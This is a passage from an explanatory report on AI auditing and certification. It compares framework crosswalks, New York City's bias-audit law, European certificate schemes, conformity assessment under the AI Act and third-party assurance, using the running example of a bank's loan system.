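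| MIT AI Risk Repository | Privacy leaks | Exact |
| AIR 2024, a list of risks drawn from regulations and company policies | Clause on personal data | Exact |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Revealing personal information in output | Exact |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Data privacy | Close |
| W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary | Unauthorised data disclosure | Close |
| AI Act | Confidentiality attacks, in Article 15(5) | Narrower |

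They conclude that one mapped risk can serve as evidence under all seven "at the conceptual level". This is useful for filing a finding, but less useful for compliance than it might seem. Four of the seven are research lists or vocabularies, which don't require evidence from anyone. The AI Act is the only binding law among them, and the provision linked to this risk, which concerns attacks, covers only part of it. If the loan system revealed a borrower's income to a user who wasn't attacking it, the leak would fit the Eticas entry but not obviously that provision.

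Galdon Clavell and colleagues also describe the Data Privacy Vocabulary as a bridge to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which they haven't mapped directly. The first link is a close match, and W3C warns against building chains from such matches. The vocabulary can help an auditor find the relevant part of the GDPR, but the auditor then has to read the law itself.

The exact match with AIUC-1 is questionable too, because one item is a harm and the other is a control against it. If the loan system leaks data, the harm is present and the control has failed. An auditor who treated the two as interchangeable could report the opposite of what happened.

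Galdon Clavell and colleagues make this distinction in their second published entry, on worse outcomes for protected groups. The entry has ten links across eight frameworks, because the MIT repository and the AI Act each have two matching items. Nine links are close, and one is broader because NIST's generative AI profile combines harmful bias with homogenisation. None is exact, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment process, which is a different kind of thing from a harm.

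Some of these links are looser than the label "close" suggests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the AI Act's ban on social scoring as distinct from the Act's general duty on bias and narrower than it, yet they rate both provisions as close matches for the same harm. They also rate ISO's impact assessment process as close to that harm. Combining the ISO link with the social scoring link would therefore imply that having an assessment procedure is much the same as not running a banned system.

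### NIST's crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists 12 crosswalks, which link NIST's AI framework to several ISO standards, to guidance from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, and to other documents such as the OECD's AI principles and the proposal for the AI Act. NIST provided three of the crosswalks and outside organisations the rest. NIST staff check that a submission represents the NIST framework accurately, links it to a freely available document and contains no advertising. Listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

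Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the 2023 crosswalk's purpose more ambitiously, as guiding users on how adopting one framework can help them meet the other's criteria. Without match labels, users can't tell from the table how much adopting one framework helps.

Microsoft provided the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 on the NIST site, which includes no labels or reasons for its pairings. It pairs the evaluation of security and resilience with seven ISO items, including one on staff roles and one on data for developing the system. An auditor can't tell from the crosswalk whether all seven are necessary or any one would be enough.

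Comparing this crosswalk with two others shows how much the links depend on the mapper. All three connect fairness to ISO/IEC 42001:

| Mapper | Item on fairness | Linked ISO control |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Evaluating fairness and bias | Assessing impacts on individuals and groups (5.4) and on society (5.5) |
| Eticas | Worse outcomes for protected groups | Having an impact assessment process (5.2) |
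| UGAF-ITS | Detecting and reducing bias | Quality of data (7.4) |

The starting items differ somewhat, so the three needn't agree completely. But depending on the table, an auditor of the loan system would ask for what the company found out about the system's effects, its procedure for finding out, or its records on data quality.

### How much of one framework another covers

How fully one framework covers another depends on the direction of the comparison. *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from IMDA, the Singapore authority behind AI Verify, matches the actions that NIST suggests for generative AI to AI Verify. All 212 actions in the table have at least one counterpart in AI Verify. In the other direction, AI Verify's dimension of reproducibility has no counterpart, and human agency and oversight has only one. A company that had carried out every NIST action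 would find almost nothing in the table to help it with those two dimensions.

In the same table, 28 of the 212 actions (13 per cent) have partners under more than one AI Verify dimension, which gives a rough measure of how often categories overlap. One action has partners under safety, fairness and data governance. The true overlap may be larger, because a mapper who records only the strongest links will leave out weaker ones.

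Galdon Clavell and colleagues measured coverage in both directions. To measure outward coverage, they checked whether each of their eight public categories has a match in each of 18 frameworks. Of the 144 combinations, 73 have a close or exact match. But one matching risk is enough for a whole category to count as matched, so a framework that mentions only one kind of unfairness can look as thorough as one that covers every kind.

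This method also can't show what the Eticas taxonomy lacks, since a category missing from the taxonomy never appears in the table. To find such gaps, the researchers compared the taxonomy with NIST's twelve generative AI risks, and only intellectual property had no match. The seven direct matches give 58 per cent coverage, and including the four partial matches raises it to 92 per cent. The first figure is safer for planning an audit, because a partial match still leaves something to check. The researchers were judging their own taxonomy, although they chose an outside list and reported the gap.

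### When a tidy row misleads

Scarfone and colleagues would fix many of these faults with better labels. Dhiman argues that some differences between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act would remain however carefully people labelled the links:

| | AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
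| What it governs | AI systems, and the companies that supply or use them | The work of managing risk throughout a system's life | An organisation's management system |
| Idea of risk | Categories fixed in advance, mostly by intended use | Something to measure in context | Something the organisation assesses and keeps improving |

A crosswalk might put the AI Act's article on data, NIST's activities for understanding data and ISO's data controls in one row because all three concern data. But a certifier could find that the software company has a sound procedure for checking data quality, while the loan system's training data still contains too few young borrowers. The company would have good evidence for the ISO column but poor evidence for the AI Act column. Dhiman considers it a serious mistake to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the law, and one that could lead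 to legal liability.

These different definitions of risk can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk because it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An assessor following NIST's approach might measure the remaining risk of a particular credit-scoring system and find it modest. Dhiman wants organisations to record the two results separately, so that a low risk measurement never replaces a legal classification.

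### The case for shared evidence

A company that ran a separate programme for each framework would repeat a lot of work. UGAF-ITS merges 154 requirements from the same three frameworks into 12 controls, and estimates that a transport operator could support them with 20 documents instead of 37, or 46 per cent fewer. The estimate relies on the researchers' own list of what separate programmes would produce. Fewer documents may also just mean longer ones, and nobody has yet measured the hours saved.

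Merging works best for documentation. The AI Act prescribes the contents of a technical file in detail, while ISO and NIST ask for documentation in more general terms, so a file that follows the Act can serve all three. Human oversight is harder to merge. According to UGAF-ITS, the Act specifies how people must be able to intervene, while ISO asks for documented management of oversight. An organisation can do either without the other, so the merged control has to require both.

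When frameworks have requirements of differing strictness, UGAF-ITS adopts the strictest one that an organisation can carry out. Meeting it also satisfies the weaker requirements, but a company might do more work than it needs to on a system that it never sells in Europe. The rule also can't combine a legal verdict of high risk with a measured verdict of modest risk, because the two are judgments about different things and neither is a stricter version of the other.

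Dhiman also supports a single set of controls and evidence, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. In his credit-scoring example, one set of model documents, bias tests, decision logs and impact assessments serves all three frameworks. UGAF-ITS leaves out eight AI Act requirements that concern outside bodies and official procedures, such as conformity assessment. Those requirements are among the reasons the legal result differs from a voluntary one.

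There is therefore a strong case for sharing evidence but a weak one for sharing conclusions. The loan system's table of wrongful refusals can go into all three files, as long as they concern the same version of the system. But an ISO certifier might consider it a good sign that the company's process found the eight-point gap, while a regulator might conclude from the same gap that the system needs fixing.

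Correctly linking a control to a risk or a law doesn't show that anyone carries it out. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) makes this point about Credo AI's Unified Control Framework, which links 42 controls to 50 risk scenarios. The control "a loan officer reviews disputed refusals" could be mapped to the right article of every law even if no loan officer ever reviews one.

### Who checks the links, and how they age

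The people who make mappings often have a stake in them. Eticas sells audits and discloses this. BSA, a software industry group, gave NIST the crosswalk to BSA's own framework. Such mappers know their own framework well, but they benefit if it appears to cover a lot. NIST's review helps only partly, because its accuracy rule concerns the NIST side of the crosswalk. When the other side is an ISO standard, many readers can't easily check it themselves because ISO sells its standards.

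Readers can spot some errors in a crosswalk without buying a standard. In the crosswalk that Microsoft provided, item B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. Item B.2.2 is the AI policy in several rows and "Customers" in one. These are probably copying mistakes, but a company that relied on the wrong row could prepare the wrong document. NIST (2023) invites comments on its own crosswalks at any time, so readers can report such errors.

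Automatic checks can miss mapping errors if they test only whether the links are complete. The software behind UGAF-ITS confirmed that all 154 requirements lead to at least one control and that no link is broken. However, UGAF-ITS cites ISO controls numbered up to A.18, but the standard's nine groups of controls run only from A.2 to A.10. It also places NIST's item on privacy risk under the control for bias.

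A better check would be for two people to map the same items separately and then compare their links. The UGAF-ITS researchers plan to do this for a sample. Eticas has its own auditors review its mappings manually and calls the mappings tentative, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues do not report how often those auditors agree.

Crosswalks also go out of date when either document changes. NIST's first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, used the final draft of the standard. INCITS, an American standards body, replaced it more than two and a half years later with *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025). The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 still cites the final draft, although ISO published the standard in December 2023. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), which covers a standard on impact assessment, also cites a draft. The text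 may have changed little between draft and publication, but a user has to compare the versions to find out.

A mapping can become outdated when a law or framework changes. Credo AI tested its framework against Colorado's AI act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026. NIST is also revising its framework, so every crosswalk to the current version will need another review. Dhiman expects his eight broad subject areas to last, but he expects the detailed links beneath them to need regular updates. He keeps his mapping in a machine-readable form that records each version.

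A mapping between frameworks can become inaccurate even if its identifiers are permanent. Eticas has broadened its entry on leaks of personal data to include confidential business information, and the old identifier now redirects to the new entry. Old links still work, but an item about personal data alone is no longer an exact match for the entry. Whoever maintains the crosswalk has to change the label to "narrower", and a test for broken links won't detect that the change is needed.

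## How the dimensions are used in audits and certification

A crosswalk can map a finding to several frameworks, but only after an auditor has looked for the problem. If the bank had hired its auditor to examine only security, the audit would have missed the gap between age groups. The choice of dimensions can therefore affect a verdict as much as the rule for combining grades.

### Who chooses the dimensions

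In the Fraunhofer catalogue and the MISSION KI standard, the dimensions an audit covers depend on how much damage a failure could do. Galdon Clavell and colleagues decide the scope separately for each client. In other audits, the client chooses the dimensions or a law prescribes them.

Bogen treats control over scope as part of an auditor's independence. She asks whether the company under review decides which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor may ask and how much of the result is published. By that test, an outside firm is less independent than it appears if the bank it audits wrote its list of questions.

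Bogen also arranges inquiries from broad to narrow. At the broad end, an auditor of a loan system might interview refused applicants without knowing what problems to expect. A narrower audit would go through a fixed list, such as the EU expert group's seven requirements. A study of age discrimination alone would be narrower still, and the narrowest inquiry would calculate one ratio and compare it with a limit. A company is more likely to act on a number above a limit, but only a broad inquiry can find a harm that nobody has defined yet. Bogen warns against sacrificing breadth for precision, and wants evaluators to set the acceptable range before they run a test.

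Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm for *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The auditors collected questions from many frameworks and had trouble deciding which ones were relevant. Their clients mainly wanted assurance to manage their reputation and relations with stakeholders.

Sewandono merged 14 frameworks into one list of questions under the expert group's seven headings. To shorten the list for a particular system, he borrowed a method from corporate sustainability reporting, in which the people affected rank the topics and the company reports on those ranked highest. He tried this in a mock audit of Public Eye, a system that monitors crowds in Amsterdam. He took the perspective of the people whose data the system processes and arrived at questions on privacy, transparency and fairness.

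Robustness was left out, which makes sense from the viewpoint of someone walking past a camera. A city official who relies on the count to decide when to close a crowded street would probably have put it first. With this method, the auditor can give a reason for each omission, but the reason depends on whom the auditor asks. Rating possible damage has the opposite weakness, because an assessor can do it without asking anyone affected. An auditor with enough time could use both methods and examine any dimension that either one selects.

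Internal audit departments often work from a risk register, a table that ranks risks by likelihood and impact. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives a hypothetical example for a developer of highly capable models. An outsider's use of the model for a cyberattack and a foreign state's theft of the model both score 15. A dangerous-capability test that misses a capability scores 10, and an employee's misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. The register gives a date of last assessment for the first two risks but not for the other two. A department that strictly followed the scores would put off the last two risks, even though it knows least about them and their scores are the least reliable.

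Brundage and colleagues describe a related tendency for outside auditors to examine what is easiest to read rather than what matters most for risk. At the bank, that would mean spending days on the model's tidy documentation and an hour on how loan officers handle middling scores. Stating in the report which dimensions the audit left out, and why, helps more than choosing a longer list of dimensions, which can't remove this bias. It also helps keep the bank's board from assuming that the model did well on the dimensions left out.

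### New York City's audit of bias alone

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the scope of the audits it requires. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit of each tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get its *impact ratio*. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, far below the 0.8 threshold in the 80 per cent rule, and still comply.

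The law doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well, whether it protects applicants' data or whether a rejected applicant can find out why. A tool that scored applicants at random would do well in the audit, like the bank that decides by coin toss. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that some of the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator.

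The law's scope is narrow even within fairness. Its required categories exclude age, disability and pregnancy, so an audit could miss a gap like the one at the bank. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats the law's calculation as a minimum and adds criteria on governance and risk assessment. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for these additions.

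#### How many employers comply

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The others didn't necessarily break the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

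Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are violating it.

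Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also cite *Null Compliance*, in which 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. These figures can be compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, so a vendor could accurately quote one and a critic the other. For example, if an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56 per cent.

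Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *s* members of the group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

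s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8, and 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool selected between 27 and 60 per cent of women, so the ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2. On this assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption is deliberately extreme, so 70 per cent is best read as an upper limit.

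An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. The employer's own applicants may make up little or none of that data, and it may use a different cut-off score from the other companies. The result then describes the tool in general rather than its effect on that employer's applicants.

#### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's summary, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

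The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It sells this kind of advice, and the larger budget may not lead to fines, but employers have more reason to take the law seriously than they did in 2024. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

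Because the narrow scope required every auditor to calculate the same ratio, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in a single public dataset, which would hardly be possible if each audit used its own criteria. But auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so 54 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out.

### What four certificates attest

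Employers in New York have to publish numbers, but a certificate usually reduces the result to a mark that a company can put on its website. The meaning of such a mark varies considerably among four schemes available in Europe: ISO/IEC 42001, the MISSION KI standard, TRUSTED AI, and a seal for trustworthy AI from the Austrian research company Know Center. TRUSTED AI is a testing scheme from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture between the certification company TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz.

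| | ISO/IEC 42001 | MISSION KI | TRUSTED AI | Know Center seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management system | One AI system in a described use | One AI system in a defined area of use | An AI project, from the research or prototype phase |
| Assessor | An accredited certification body | The company itself, or the company with an adviser such as VDE | TÜV Austria | Know Center, then the applicant |
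| Evidence | Policies, processes and records | Graded answers and documented measures | Technical inspections and tests | Know Center's assessment and a plan for self-monitoring |
| Validity | Typically three years, with annual checks | No period announced | No period announced | 24 months |
| Public information on uptake | UK accreditation of certifiers still a pilot in September 2025 | No figure announced | "Numerous projects", without a count | No figure in the guideline |

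Dhiman says ISO/IEC 42001 certification addresses how an organisation establishes, runs and improves its governance of AI. Laws, contracts and circumstances, rather than the standard itself, define which risks are unacceptable. A certifier therefore doesn't have to calculate the loan system's gap in wrongful refusals, but must return every year.

The MISSION KI assessment ends in a report that shows how far the system meets the standard and where the company could improve the system. VDE, which helped write the standard, offers support throughout the process (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Its experts hold a workshop with the client, and together they prepare the analysis of protection needs, take turns on the assessment and document the results.

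This arrangement suits a start-up that has never assessed an AI system. But the client and a paid adviser decide together which dimensions matter and how well the system does on them, so a customer should read the report as an assisted self-assessment. VDE promotes it as structured proof of quality for investors and public tenders, where readers might assume the adviser is more independent of the client. The bank couldn't sensibly use this kind of assessment for the loan system, which is high-risk, but could use it for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

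The **TRUSTED AI** scheme assesses whether a system demonstrably has the quality it needs for its defined use. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the issuer, the scheme covers robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use, as well as technical performance. The release doesn't mention fairness, which may come under responsible use.

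TRUSTIFAI's managing director argues in the release that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. The scheme is stronger than MISSION KI on that point because TÜV Austria issues the certificate. However, TRUSTIFAI, which TÜV Austria partly owns, also offers to help companies build their governance and find gaps before certification. A customer would want to know whether the people who advised a company also helped decide whether to certify it.

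Know Center's *Trustworthy AI*, the guideline that has governed its seal since April 2026, includes familiar dimensions such as data protection, transparency and human oversight. It adds digital sovereignty, economic viability and digital humanism. Under digital sovereignty, a European company has to carry out the research in Europe, and the applicant should avoid depending on individual large technology corporations. If the bank moved its loan system to an American company's cloud, it could do worse on this criterion even if every loan applicant got the same decision as before.

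The economic criterion is a single sentence stating that more autonomous processes lead to higher productivity. An assessor can't test a system against that claim, and it conflicts with the seal's own criterion on human oversight. For example, a loan officer who reviews every score protects applicants but makes the process less autonomous.

These additions follow from the issuer's aims. Know Center wants the seal to strengthen Austria's and Europe's position in business and innovation, and as a European research company it can itself meet the sovereignty criterion on where the research takes place. It is fine for a seal to promote European technology as long as buyers know that this is part of what it certifies, but they can't learn that from the words "trustworthy AI".

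Know Center awards the seal at its discretion, so even an applicant who meets the criteria has no legal right to it. After the first assessment, applicants monitor themselves at set intervals, confirm to Know Center that they are doing so, and keep the records for five years. The seal therefore depends on the applicant's own checks for much of the 24 months.

### When the AI Act requires an outside body

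The four schemes are voluntary. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, but in most cases the provider may carry it out alone. Under Article 43, as legislators adopted it in 2024, the procedure depends on the kind of system:

- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition: a provider that fully applies the relevant European standards may choose between checking the system itself and hiring a notified body. Without such standards, it needs the notified body.
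- **Other uses on the Act's high-risk list**, including credit scoring, hiring and education: the provider checks the system itself.
- **AI in products that EU safety law already covers**, such as medical devices: the provider follows the product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body.

The company behind the loan system would therefore assess its own product against Articles 9 to 15 and sign a declaration. For hiring tools, neither the EU nor New York City gives applicants an independent check of the whole system. The EU covers data, documentation, oversight, accuracy and security but lets the provider assess its own work, while New York City requires an independent auditor for only one dimension.

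The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A certificate from a notified body lasts at most four years for uses on the high-risk list and five years for products.

European standards are supposed to make these requirements specific. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose, authorities presume that the system meets the matching requirements. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. Its 2025 work programme divided the subject differently from the Act:

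| Subject of the planned standard | Where the Act deals with it |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 |
| Bias | Mainly Article 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12, 13 and 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| Quality management | Article 17 |

The committee merged three articles into one standard and split two others. The bank's problem with young borrowers would fall under three of these standards, on datasets, bias and accuracy. If the three working groups define demographic groups or error rates differently, the provider could meet one standard and fail another with the same results.

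According to APA-OTS, work on the standards was still under way in September 2026. TÜV Austria and its partners see this as a reason to certify now. Some of their experts sit on the standards committees, so their scheme may anticipate the final text fairly well, but a company that certifies early bears the risk that the text changes. Providers of biometric systems also can't choose self-assessment until the standards exist.

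The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 on an amendment that postponed them. Systems on the list of high-risk uses, including the loan system, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Dhiman observes that the obligations have stayed much the same, so a company that prepared for the original deadline has probably not wasted its work.

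### Audits of frontier developers

For developers of the most capable models, lawmakers and auditors focus more on the company than on a single product. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Two developers have already given outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded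 assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These assessors can see much more than someone who tests a finished model from outside. On Bogen's scale of independence, though, a scope agreed with the developer ranks below one the assessor sets alone, because the developer has a say in which questions are asked. The comparison with bank examiners is also generous in one respect, because a bank, unlike a developer, can't end its examination by withdrawing from an agreement.

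All four risks in the invented register concern misuse, theft or a failed test for dangerous capabilities. Like developers' own capability lists, it leaves out fairness and explanations. A company whose models might help with a major cyberattack can defend that priority, but millions of people also use the same models for ordinary purposes. A bank that builds a loan assistant on one of these models can't treat a good frontier audit as evidence that the assistant is fair.

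The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend are harder to define than a test of one model. If the law or contract holds a developer only to its own safety framework, the developer sets the criteria for its own audit, and a developer with a cautious framework can fail on more points than one with a vague framework.

### What the assurance market lacks

All these audits need competent auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the gaps the British government saw in AI assurance. It reports that the UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up only a small part of this market.

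The government identified four barriers:

1. **Quality.** Customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues any of them.
2. **Skills.** Auditors need a combination of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of the sector, and no clear training route provides it.
3. **Access to information.** Companies withhold training data and models for commercial reasons, or because they don't know what an auditor needs.
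4. **Innovation.** Auditors see little of how developers build new systems, which makes it hard to design tests for them.

The government considered certifying assurance methods, such as a procedure for bias audits, and accrediting whole firms, but judged the market too immature for either. Certifying a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to improve the method later. New York's experience supports this caution, since the city prescribed a formula before auditors agreed on how to apply it.

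The government preferred to start by certifying or registering individual professionals. A year later, a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, was working on this with the department's support, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to register, so it was not a neutral choice of chair, though it has experience of running a profession.

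Better auditors would help with the judgements that every framework requires, such as whether a five-point limit is reasonable, but they would help less with access. A well-qualified auditor who can't see the loan system's training data still can't find out how few young borrowers it contains. The department planned to map what auditors need to see and to look for ways to make companies follow good practice in providing it.

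### Documents or test results

Critics argue that certification rewards documentation. Dhiman cites a substantial literature that faults the AI Act for relying more on correct procedure than on continuing assessment of what systems do. This criticism applies even more directly to management-system certificates. A large company with a compliance department can produce the required procedures more easily than a small company can, even if the small company has the better model.

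Test results go out of date when a model changes. If the software company retrains its model every month, it will release 36 versions during a three-year certificate. A measurement of the first version is weak evidence about the thirtieth, whereas a rule requiring the company to calculate the gap before each release applies to every version. Galdon Clavell and colleagues record the exact version of their taxonomy used in each audit. A certificate of test results would similarly have to name the model version, so, read strictly, it would cover the loan system for only one month.

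The reply is strong only when a process produces results, not just more documents. A company could review fairness regularly and still release 36 biased versions. A rule to calculate the gap in wrongful refusals before each release, and to withhold any version where it exceeds five points, would prevent this if someone checked that the company followed it. A certifier could check at the annual ISO/IEC 42001 visit by picking two or three past releases without warning, asking for the calculation and running it again on the stored model and data.

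Publishing results isn't enough either. New York's impact ratios, for example, are based on incomplete data. The most informative certificate for the bank would combine a repeated process with a recent measurement, and would name the model version, the dimensions examined and the kinds of change that would require a new assessment.
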